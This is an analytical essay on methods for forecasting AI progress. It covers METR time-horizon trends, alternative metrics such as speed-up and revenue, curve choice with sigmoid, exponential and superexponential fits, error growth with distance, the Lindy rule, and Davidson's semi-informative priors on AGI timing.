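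I would not be surprised if both sides were partly right, with a modest length enough for some programming jobs and no length enough for others.

"Replace programmers" covers both, so a forecast should name the job before it names the date.

### Speed-up and revenue as alternatives

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project turned to alternatives to the time horizon, including how much AI speeds up coding and how much revenue it brings in. Both are closer to real work than a test suite is, but each needs its own bridge assumption.

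Speed-up, which researchers also call uplift, is the time a piece of work takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. It suits claims about faster AI research, but a speed-up in coding is not a speed-up in research. If coding takes up a share s of the work and AI makes it k times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If coding takes 40% of the time on a job and the other 60% takes as long as before, making coding ten times faster makes the whole job 1.56 times faster. Even instant coding would make it only 1.67 times faster.

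Measuring it is also difficult, because someone has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. Companies more often count activity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists lines of code changed and research experiments among the outputs it tracks, and also tracks agent use relative to labour costs. All of these could rise steeply while useful discoveries rose only a little. Evidence on research as a whole is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, while METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

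One advantage of using revenue as a measure is that customers pay for AI after dealing with its mistakes. Revenue also has no ceiling like the one in METR's suite, and developers cannot raise it just by training on the test. But it depends on prices, competition and the number of users as well as on capability. Revenue could grow tenfold because ten times as many people subscribe to the same assistant, or stall during a price war while the models keep improving. A forecaster would need to know how much of the revenue comes from work that programmers used to do.

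### Forecasts compared with work inside AI companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the writer and investor Naam compared forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal use of AI. According to Faisal's summary, Naam put the 80% success horizon on real work at about 9 minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI.

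Naam then estimated the same models' METR horizons from their scores on Epoch AI's benchmark index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimates were roughly six hours for Google's models, 41 times Google's figure, and nine hours for OpenAI's, 33 times OpenAI's figure. The original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 110 times too high for both companies. A separate estimate for the best models on 1 September was 26.7 hours, which Naam gives as 133 times OpenAI's central figure. That ratio implies an OpenAI figure of 12 minutes, not 16, so the size of the gap depends partly on which figure is used.

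OpenAI's published results suggest the same thing. The company acknowledges that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the company's headline result, that agents finish 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This gives a rough check on Naam's 80% horizon. A curve of METR's form that passes through 80% at 16 minutes and 46% at just under three hours crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours, and starting from 12 minutes gives nearly the same answer. Naam's short horizon is therefore compatible with OpenAI's more flattering result.

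A horizon of 2.2 hours is about one-eighteenth of a 40-hour week. If the horizon on real work stays that far below the horizon on METR's tasks and grows at the same rate, it lags by 4.2 doublings, or 15 months. It would then reach the length of the year-long software project from the opening example around October 2029 instead of July 2028, and the answer to the question about 2028 would change from yes to no, even at the fast rate. This assumes that OpenAI's research tasks are typical of software projects, which they may not be.

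A constant gap only delays a forecast, but a widening one undermines it. Naam argues that the gap is widening, and Faisal reports that it has roughly tripled since June. The gap with METR's measured trend cannot have tripled, because a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows only 2.2-fold between June and October, and Naam says that OpenAI's real-work horizon also grew, though much more slowly. The gap could have tripled only against a forecast that rises faster than METR's trend, so some of the widening reflects an aggressive forecast rather than slow progress at OpenAI.

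Naam lists three objections from critics: the index may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some real tasks are impossible. The last objection weakens a comparison at 80% the most. METR removes confusing or faulty tasks from its suite, but real requests can fail because a file is missing or the idea is unworkable. If 15% of requests were impossible, an AI would need to succeed at 94% of the rest to succeed 80% of the time overall. On the illustrative curve with β = 0.6, this alone makes the 80% horizon five times shorter. If 20% were impossible, even a nearly perfect AI would succeed less than 80% of the time, so it would have no 80% horizon.

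The same 15% of impossible tasks shortens the horizon at 50% success by only a third. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a good part of the 33-fold gap at 80%, but they would leave a gap of about twelvefold at 50%. Changes in what people delegate might explain some of the rest. Staff are likely to give agents harder problems as the agents improve, so the success rate on three-hour tasks could stay level even as the agents got better. To check this, OpenAI would have to test old and new models on the same sample of past requests.

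Naam's title overstates the evidence. METR's chart shows performance on METR's tasks, so poor results on other tasks do not make it wrong. But many forecasters have used it as a guide to work inside OpenAI and Google, and those results make it a bad one, at least without a large correction. Naam also accepts that METR understands the problem and has been working on it.

### Abilities that have no trend yet

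Epoch AI has warned against the opposite mistake of extending only what AI can already do, which leads forecasters to understate how much it will change. This criticism applies to Naam's comparison if someone uses it to forecast the next decade, because a record of the tasks that staff delegate today gives little evidence about tasks that nobody would yet think of delegating.

A measure that records only finished successes can miss most of the progress towards the first one, as METR's evaluation-design task shows. If METR had recorded only whether its staff could use a design, the results would have been zero a year ago and zero in November 2026, and a trend extrapolated from them would stay at zero. But in METR's ratings, the best model moved from clearly below the bar to slightly above it.

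This warning does not include a date, however. A new ability would leave no trace in the record, but that does not make it likely to appear by 2030. A forecaster can reasonably assign some probability to abilities outside the measured series, but has to base the amount on other evidence, such as the history of earlier abilities that appeared after a long run of failures.

### Questions to ask of any metric

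Four questions apply to revenue, benchmark indices and time horizons alike:

1. What does it sample? Read ten of the tasks, or find out which customers and products make up the total. If the work in the forecast is missing, look for a second measure that includes it before adjusting the first by guesswork.
2. Is it near its ceiling? Count how many items the best system still fails. When only a handful remain, a harder version is worth waiting for, and a few models should take both versions so that the old and new results can share a scale.
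3. Do developers train for it? Compare it with a similar test that they had little reason to target. If progress on that test is much slower, the slower rate is the safer one for work that nobody can score automatically.
4. What links it to the claim? Write down the value that would be enough before calculating the date, and ask someone who expects a different date to do the same. If neither can name a value that would change their mind, they are not really disagreeing about the trend.

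## Choosing the curve and stating the error

After choosing a measure, a forecaster picks a curve to fit to the data. Past data are seldom enough to settle which one, because curves that lie close together over the measured years can be far apart a year or two later.

### Three curves through the same points

An exponential has a constant doubling time T, so a quantity that starts at H₀ follows

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

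A sigmoid reaches its turning point, where growth starts to slow, at half its ceiling. In superexponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. Many curves have this property, and in the simplest, each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before.

The table shows an invented time horizon that starts at one hour. The exponential doubles every four months. The sigmoid first grows at nearly the same rate but has a ceiling of 1,000 hours. The superexponential's first doubling takes 4.4 months, and each later doubling takes 5% less time than the one before.

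| Months | Sigmoid (hours) | Exponential (hours) | Superexponential (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.9 | 8 | 7.3 |
| 24 | 60 | 64 | 74 |
| 36 | 340 | 510 | 1,200 |
| 48 | 800 | 4,100 | 42,000 |

After two years the curves are still within 25% of each other, which is much less than the uncertainty in METR's recent measurements. After four years the highest is more than 50 times the lowest.

A ceiling is particularly hard to see in advance. When a sigmoid has reached a given percentage of its ceiling, it is that same percentage below its matching exponential. It is only 10% lower at a tenth of the ceiling, and only 50% lower, or one doubling behind, at the turning point. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was several doublings wide, so AI could pass a turning point months before anyone could see it in the measurements.

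The same thing happens with real data. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (June 2025), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's 11 data points. Each curve had three adjustable parameters, and they fit the data almost equally well. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

### Which years to fit

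A forecaster who settles on an exponential still has to choose which years to fit. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, gives doubling times for three periods. The last column shows how long a five-hour horizon, roughly that of the best model at the start of 2026, would become after one year at each doubling time.

| Years fitted | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon after one year |
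|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold | 16 hours |
| 2024–2025 | 4 months | 8-fold | 40 hours |
| 2025 only | 3 months | 16-fold | 80 hours |

Errors in the human task times matter much less here, since ErnestScribbler found that they never moved the doubling time by more than 10%.

A short period reflects current conditions better, but it contains few models. Suppose six models come out at even intervals over one year, and each lies about half a doubling above or below the true trend. If the fitted doubling time is 3.5 months, the usual range of two standard errors either side of the fitted slope corresponds to doubling times of 2.6 to 5.4 months. With fifteen models over six years, the standard error would be about eight times smaller, but the fitted slope would be an average over the whole period, which may include years when progress worked differently.

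Estimates for short periods also change quickly. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time for that year at about 135 days, or 4.4 months. Five months later, after METR had added new models and changed its tasks, the estimate for the same year was three months.

In METR's November 2026 update, the 50% horizon was still growing at the fast rate, despite a good argument that this rate would not last. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the fast growth to reinforcement learning, on which developers had been spending a rapidly growing share of their computation. That share can't keep multiplying once it is large, so the post's best guess was a slowdown in 2026 and a full return to seven-month doublings in 2027. A reader pointed out that on METR's 80% chart the slowdown seemed to have begun already, after OpenAI's o3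 model of April 2025. The slowdown may still come in 2027, but including it in a forecast for 2026 would have made the forecast too low.

A recent run of good results can also come from a single jump rather than a steeper slope. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, and this fit the points about equally well. The forecasts differ because a jump raises the forecast once, whereas a steeper slope raises it more every year. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise said it was unclear whether recent results on its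 tests of hacking ability represented a new, faster trend.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra had to make this choice in January 2026, when she forecast the best 50% horizon at the end of the year. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, puts the leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, at 4 hours and 50 minutes. Cotra took it as about five hours. Doubling every seven months for a year gives 5 × 2^(12/7), or about 16 hours, while doubling every four months gives 5 × 2³, or 40 hours.

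Cotra did not know whether the faster pace was real, so she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Those percentiles almost exactly matched the forecasts from the slow and fast rates. She gave only a 20% chance to progress faster than the rate of the previous two years, although the trend in the 2025 models alone implied 80 hours.

In March, Cotra wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra didn't take that figure literally, but she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess was over 100 hours. Going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months requires a doubling about every 3.3 months.

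Faisal reports a horizon of about one working week, or 40 hours, in METR's November update, which is the top of Cotra's January range. Six more weeks at the current rate would bring the horizon to about 52 hours by the end of the year. On these figures, her January median was about one doubling too low and her March guess about one doubling too high. Neither miss is certain, because METR's one-week figure could be off by a doubling.

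### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

METR's original 2025 paper considered a sigmoid and put its turning point far in the future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), often called the Wharton paper, fitted a sigmoid to 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). That curve's turning point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

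The result depends heavily on how Ge and colleagues measured the fit. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error of the horizon itself. A 10% error on a model with a horizon of 160 minutes is then 16 minutes, or 256 when squared, while the same percentage error on a one-minute model adds only 0.01. The early models therefore hardly count, and the curve mostly follows the last few, whose horizons rose in roughly a straight line when plotted in minutes.

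The sigmoid looks much better on this measure, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential (typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes). But Ge and colleagues chose the sigmoid's parameters to minimise this error, while METR minimised a different one. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, and the comparison is in-sample, meaning that the curves were scored on the same 15 models used to fit them. Ge and colleagues acknowledge all of this and call the comparison unfair.

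A sigmoid's turning point is at half its ceiling, so a known turning point also implies a ceiling. A turning point in June 2025 would fall between the releases of o3 in April and GPT-5 in August. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original horizons for them as 92 and 137 minutes. Half the ceiling would therefore be about 100 to 115 minutes, and the ceiling between three and four hours. The next leading model that METR scored, Claude Opus 4.5, exceeded that ceiling at 4 hours and 50 minutes, and Opus 4.6 followed at about 12 hours. METR scored Opus 4.6 on the new task suite, but the change of suite had raised Opus 4.5's score by only about a tenth.

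Ge and colleagues built a second model, in which capability is the product of two sigmoids. One represents the base model, and the other represents "reasoning", the training that teaches a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. They estimated that the base sigmoid reached its inflection point in November 2024 and that the reasoning sigmoid would reach its own in June 2026. The product stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

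The idea behind it is good, because when the effects of several technologies multiply, each can level off while the total keeps growing. In the mathematical version, the growth rate is roughly proportional to the number of technologies that have not yet passed their inflection points, so growth slows step by step unless new technologies arrive. Ge and colleagues say that the forecast depends on whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and that METR's data cannot settle this. The November 2026 update shows no levelling off so far. This counts against the second model's forecast unless such a breakthrough has arrived since, in which case the model needs a third sigmoid. The model is hard to refute if it can gain a sigmoid whenever growth continues.

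They said they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They called continued exponential growth plausible. They showed that 15 data points cannot exclude a sigmoid, but they also wrote that the data "does not support exponential growth", a much stronger claim that does not follow from that result. The later conference version, *Position*, keeps both the aim and the stronger claim, and also calls for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts.

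### Calling the turn too early

In the Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander lists forecasters who expected a trend to level off too soon, starting with the Wharton paper. That is a little harsh on people who said they were not making a forecast, but his two other cases have much longer records.

One example is the United Nations' projections of birth rates. In countries where birth rates were falling, successive projections showed the decline slowing almost at once, but the rates kept falling at the old pace. The other is solar power. Year after year, projections showed new installations levelling off, but actual installations kept growing at about the same rate. Alexander credits the solar projections to a "World Energy Organization", but the initials WEO on the chart stand for the *World Energy Outlook*, a yearly report from the International Energy Agency.

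In both cases the forecasters were right that the trend had to end some day. They were wrong to predict that it would end soon, and to repeat that prediction in the next edition after the trend had continued. If an organisation predicts a bend every year for ten years, at most one of those predictions can have the right date.

Alexander chose these examples because the sigmoid failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often it fails. His post also includes the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines but did level off, at about 3,500 km/h. Anyone who predicted that it would keep rising was wrong, and it would be easy to compile a list of failed exponentials too.

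Knowing what causes the growth would justify forecasting an early turning point. An epidemiologist can forecast the peak of an epidemic from the infection rate and the number of people still susceptible, well before growth in cases slows. An engineer could have worked out the limits of a ramjet. The argument that reinforcement learning will soon take up a large share of AI computation is of this kind, because it gives a reason for a turning point and a rough date.

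### Testing curves on later data

When the process is poorly understood, a forecaster can at least check which curves would have worked before. In an out-of-sample test, the forecaster fits each curve to early data and scores it on data that came later. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with its own benchmark index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. For the time horizon, the test went as follows:

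1. Take the data up to January 2024 and fit eight candidate curves to them.
2. Compare each curve with the models released afterwards, and record the typical error over the next 3, 6, 9 and 12 months.
3. Add the next model to the fitted data and repeat, until the data run out.
4. Rank the curves by their average error at six months, a distance that Epoch AI chose in advance.

The test used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line meant exponential growth. The other candidates were a line with a possible break, two separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that bend upwards. The steepest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

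Progress had accelerated on all the measures except WeirdML V2. On those three, the pair of separate lines did best overall, with the line for reasoning models starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. But on any one measure, several of the upward-bending curves did about as well. Epoch AI checked this by removing single data points or blocks of points to see whether another curve would then do best. It concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

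This is much better evidence than an in-sample fit, because an extra parameter gives a curve no automatic advantage on data it was not fitted to. But none of the eight curves levels off at a ceiling, so the test could not have favoured a sigmoid like the one in the Wharton paper. Epoch AI also drew up its list in 2026, when it was already known that reasoning models had been important. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to draw a separate line for them.

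The test also covers a year at most. A hyperbola and a pair of straight lines can agree for six months and then differ greatly after three years, so a good score at six months supports a forecast for next spring much more than one for 2030. There won't be enough data for a three-year test of the faster trend until about 2027.

### The Lindy rule

Alexander suggests a default for people who have no idea what drives a trend. It is Lindy's law, under which a process will probably continue for about as long as it has lasted already. If a trend has lasted t years, the probability that it lasts at least s more is

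P = t / (t + s)

The formula assumes that we observe the trend at a random moment in its lifetime, so the share of its lifetime that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A trend that has lasted t years will last at least s more exactly when that share is at most t/(t + s), which has probability t/(t + s).

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that the trend lasts two more years is 7/9, or 78%, so the chance of a break within two years is 22%. He says the trend should last another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. The average under this formula is infinite, because very long survivals are not rare enough to keep it finite.

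For AI to reach the year-long software project in July 2028, METR's fast trend has to last another 20 months from November 2026. The chance that it will depends on which trend we count. It is 83% if we count exponential growth of any kind since 2019, which makes the trend 7.9 years old, and 63% if we count only the faster doubling since the start of 2024, which makes it 2.9 years old. The trend could also break by speeding up, in which case AI would get there sooner.

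In several situations the rule is unjustified:

- We know something about the cause. The rule gives an 80-year-old person an even chance of reaching 160, because it ignores ageing. Limits on energy or investment are similar knowledge about AI.
- The moment is not random. People often start paying attention to a trend because it has just sped up or just become famous, and these may be unusual points in its life.
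- Someone chose the starting date after seeing the data. Moving it from 2019 to 2024 almost doubles the chance of a break within two years, from about 20% to 41%.
- The extrapolation goes on for many doublings. Seven more years at 3.6 months per doubling would multiply the horizon by about ten million and take it from one week to roughly 200,000 working years. At that length the measure no longer means much, whatever happens to AI.

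The rule is most useful for checking forecasts by people who claim to know nothing about the mechanism. Someone who treats AI as a black box and still expects progress to stop next year has no reason for choosing that date.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

The *AI 2027* scenario came out in April 2025 with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two methods extrapolates METR's 80% horizon until it is long enough for a superhuman coder.

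The forecast started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. Two of the forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, gave roughly equal weight to an exponential curve and a superexponential one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Lifland put the horizon a superhuman coder would need at ten years, and Jurkovic put it at six weeks.

If α is the percentage by which each doubling shrinks and T₀ is the first doubling time, then n doublings take

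t = (T₀ / α) × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)

As n grows, the second bracket approaches 1, so the total never exceeds T₀/α. With these inputs the limit is 45 months, so the curve reaches infinity before the end of 2029.

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The choice of curve moves the date for Lifland's threshold by three years. The table leaves out a later step, in which AI speeds up AI research and brings all four dates closer.

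Titotal objected that the forecasters had barely argued for this curve and had treated the 10% as certain. Reaching the ten-year threshold takes 51 months with a value of 5% and 28 months with 15%. Titotal also noticed that the date when the curve reaches infinity does not depend on the starting horizon. Another critic had started the simulation with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026.

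The second method, which the forecasters preferred, began with a sigmoid fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, using a ceiling they had guessed. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fitted curve put AI close to the maximum already, which titotal did not believe either. The simulation never used the forecasters' sigmoid; it used each forecaster's own judgement of when AI would master RE-Bench.

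In their reply, the AI 2027 forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data, and they fixed a bug that titotal had found in the calculation of how much AI speeds up research. That fix alone delayed the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by about nine months. Together, the corrections from titotal and another critic moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. Even so, the forecasters thought they should have given superexponential growth more weight.

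Their answer to the nanosecond problem is convincing. They argue that how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable AI is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. A model with a 15-nanosecond horizon would be about 36 doublings behind, and its first doubling would take 16 years. The horizon would then reach infinity about 160 years later than in the original forecast.

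They also gave two reasons for the shape of the curve. One is that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If AI reaches that level by some finite date, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially before then. The other is that very long tasks all rely on the same general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at some of these tasks should improve at the rest. Cotra partly agrees, because she suspects many long projects are collections of shorter tasks, though she doubts that dividing them up would fully work.

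The first reason assumes that AI will surpass people at every length, which is close to what the forecast is supposed to establish. Even if we grant that assumption, the upward bend could come in 2027 or in 2045, and the argument gives no basis for the 10% figure. Lifland's intuition was that the effect becomes substantial only for tasks of weeks or months, a range METR had barely begun to measure. Below that range, difficulty rises by a nearly constant step per doubling, apart from the flat stretch Fithian found. The data therefore neither support the curve nor rule it out.

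Critics sometimes tested the AI 2027 model against a graph that, as Lifland confirmed to titotal, did not come from the model. The graph showed four hours by the end of 2025. When METR gave GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 25 minutes that August, a commenter replying to tdo still cited the graph and called the result strong evidence against the superexponential model. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes in February 2025, the model's exponential and superexponential curves both give about 35 minutes for August. GPT-5's lower score was evidence that a 4.5-month doubling time was too short, but it was not evidence for either curve over the other, because the two had hardly begun to separate.

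### How error grows with distance

A forecast also needs a range, and the range should widen with time. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond estimated how fast it should widen in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They collected past costs for 53 technologies, made forecasts at many past dates using only earlier data, and compared the errors with those predicted by a simple model. In that model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate.

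If the shocks are independent with standard deviation K, and the forecaster estimates the trend from m years of data, the error τ years ahead has variance

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated slope, which puts the forecast further off each year, so this term grows with the square of how far ahead the forecast goes. It is also larger when the fitted period is short.

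We can apply the formula to the time horizon by calculating K from Cotra's January forecast. Her range of 15 to 40 hours implies a standard deviation of 0.84 doublings after one year. With seven years of data, that makes K about 0.79 doublings. Dividing and multiplying the central forecast by the factor in the table gives an 80% range.

| Years ahead | Trend from 7 years of data | Trend from 2 years of data |
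|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 19 |
| 10 | 32 | 230 |

The length of the fitted period hardly matters for next year's forecast. For 2036, fitting only the last two years gives a range from 1/230 of the central value to 230 times it, which is little better than no forecast. These ranges are probably still too narrow. Farmer and Lafond found that shocks tend to persist from one year to the next, which makes the errors larger than independent shocks would. The formula also assumes that the underlying trend never changes.

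By stating the error, a forecaster can answer the question about year-long software projects with a probability instead of a yes or no. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would double 7.0 times between November 2026 and the end of 2028, 1.4 more than needed. If the forecaster fits that rate to the three years since 2024, the standard deviation is 1.5 doublings and the probability of success is about 83%. At 196 days per doubling, fitted to seven years, the horizon falls 1.7 doublings short and the probability is about 10%. Both probabilities are for METR's kind of task, and they differ almost entirely because of which years the forecaster fits.

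## Setting a prior from reference classes

Trend extrapolation can't answer every question. METR can extend its chart of software tasks for years without learning when AI could do every other kind of mental work, and there is no series of measurements from which to extrapolate human extinction. A forecaster can still estimate a probability by choosing similar past cases, counting how often the outcome occurred, and adjusting for the differences. If 3 of 20 similar research projects succeeded within ten years, the base rate is 15%, and a forecaster who thinks the new project is harder than most might lower the estimate to 10%.

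No one has built AGI, so its historical base rate is zero. Using that rate as the forecast would imply that AGI can never arrive, so the forecaster needs a rule for estimating the probability of events that have not happened yet.

### Laplace's rule of succession

In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, q, and started by assuming that every value of q from 0 to 1 was equally likely.

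The same reasoning works for a run of failures. If the chance of success is q, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Bayes' rule therefore weights each value of q by (1 − q)ⁿ, and the probability that the next trial succeeds is the weighted average of q:

∫ q(1 − q)ⁿ dq / ∫ (1 − q)ⁿ dq = [1 / ((n + 1)(n + 2))] / [1 / (n + 1)] = 1 / (n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then taking the share of successes gives the same result.

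Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to AGI, two years before publishing the model of AI gradually taking over work. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI research became a field at a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 yearly trials, all failures, and the chance for the next year was 1/66. The chance of failing in each of the 16 years to 2036 was

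65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 = 80%

which left 20% for AGI.

Davidson rejected this answer because of the rule's high starting probability. It would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The ten-year figure also changes with the length of a trial, to 83% for two-year trials and 99% for one-month trials, although nothing about AI has changed.

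### Davidson's general form

Davidson replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability, p, which the forecaster chooses. After n failures, the next trial succeeds with probability

1 / (1/p + n)

Setting p = 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. Setting p = 1/300 is the same as using Laplace's rule after 298 failures that happened before anyone started counting. Those extra failures represent the general knowledge that ambitious projects take a long time. Multiplying the yearly chances of failure as before, nearly everything cancels, and the probability of at least one success in the next k trials is

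k / (1/p + n + k − 1)

For the 16 years to 2036, with n = 64, p = 1/300 gives 16/379, or 4.2%, and p = 1/2 gives 16/81, or 20%. Both match Davidson's report. (A summary by Epoch AI, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), gives 4% as the first-trial probability itself, which is a slip.)

Another input determines how firmly the forecaster holds on to p. Davidson calls it the number of virtual successes, v, and with it, n in the first formula becomes n/v. He mostly used v = 1 but also thought v = 0.5 reasonable. Using 0.5 lowers the 4.2% to 3.6%.

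Setting the first-trial probability at 1/300 means believing in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of arriving within 299 years. Someone who expects a wait that long learns little from a few decades of failure. The 64 failures reduce the yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/66 under Laplace's rule, but only from 1/300 to 1/364 under Davidson's preferred value. Failure since the 1950s is therefore a poor argument for a forecast near zero. To put the probability of AGI by 2036 below about 1%, a forecaster who counts from 1956 must have thought at the start that AGI would probably take more than 1,500 years.

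### What counts as a trial, and from when

Calendar years ignore how hard people are trying. Davidson also counted trials in two other ways:

- Researcher effort: every 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done is a trial. Davidson estimated that the total was growing by 11% a year, against 4.3% for American research in general, so AI was getting more trials per year than a typical field. The probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%.
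- Compute: every 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system is a trial. Computation was getting cheaper and developers were spending more on it, so a great many trials would take place before 2036. The probability rises to 15%, partly because Davidson gave half the weight here to versions that start counting much later.

Davidson's central estimate gave each of the three definitions a weight of 30% and put the other 10% on AGI being impossible. He then reduced the weight of the versions that had given AGI the highest probability of arriving before 2020. The result was 7.5%, which he reported as about 8%. Cautious inputs throughout gave about 1%, and aggressive ones gave 18%. He says he set the weights by intuition.

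The starting date matters a lot if p is high and much less if it is low.

| Counting starts in | AGI by 2036 if p = 1/300 | AGI by 2036 if p = 1/50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4.8% | 19% |
| 1956 | 4.2% | 12% |
| 1650 | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| 5000 BC | 0.22% | 0.23% |

Each date has a rationale. Around 2000, a computer as powerful as the brain first became affordable for a very large project. Around 1650, philosophers began trying to represent thought as a system of symbols. People have arguably been trying to automate their work for as long as societies have existed.

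The last row is misleading because it gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as 2019. Davidson weighted early years by population, economic growth or technological progress, which reduced the roughly 7,000 trials before 1956 to between 139 and 220. With p = 1/300, the probability is then about 3%, close to the original estimate.

### Which technologies are comparable

The choice of p matters most, and Davidson based it on four reference classes. The table applies the formula to his estimate from each class, for the 16 years from 2020 and for the ten years from the end of 2026.

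| Reference class | p | By 2036, seen from 2020 | By 2036, seen from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of a serious research field, optimistic reading | 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| The same, cautious reading | 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| The same, lower bound | 1/3000 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 8.9% | below 5.6% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 7.7% | below 4.8% |
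| Notable mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 6.4% | 4.0% |

The first class produces both the highest and the lowest figures. Davidson listed 11 successful projects with a median completion time of 75 years, which seems to support a high p, but he picked them from fields that succeeded, and nobody knows how many equally serious efforts failed. On the cautious reading, which accounts for these unknown failures, AGI has a 25% chance in the first century of work. Two forecasters who agree on the class can therefore still differ by a factor of 24 in the figure they draw from it.

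Mathematical conjectures have the best data of any of the classes, but Davidson considered them the least relevant. Transformative technologies are more relevant, but he counted only two past cases. His reviewers proposed other classes, including ancient ambitions, such as immortality and turning lead into gold, and the time it took to get from the first idea of a technology to a working version, as with flight. He did not work out what these classes would imply.

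### What the prior leaves out

Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received a yearly report on the amount of research and computation and whether AGI had arrived. He left out what AI systems could do so that others could add partial progress to his prior as separate evidence.

This makes the prior behave oddly in 2026, when it gives the same forecast as it would if AI had made no progress since GPT-3. METR still finds tasks at which people do better than any model, so AGI in Davidson's sense has not arrived. The prior counts the six years since 2020 as failures, and with p = 1/300 the probability of AGI by 2036 has fallen from 4.2% to 2.6%. Nearly all of the fall comes from having ten years left instead of sixteen, because the yearly chance has only dropped from 1/364 to 1/370.

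Davidson thought in 2021 that leaving out AI capabilities made his near-term figures too high, because the systems of the day were so far from AGI. He calculated that his central 8% would fall to 4.6% for someone who could rule out AGI before the end of 2025. By now the omission more likely makes the figures too low. If today's AI capabilities are ten times as probable in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it does not, a prior of 2.6% rises to 21%. The factor of ten is only an illustration, but a forecaster who stays at 2.6% is treating today's capabilities as equally probable in both worlds, which is much harder to defend.

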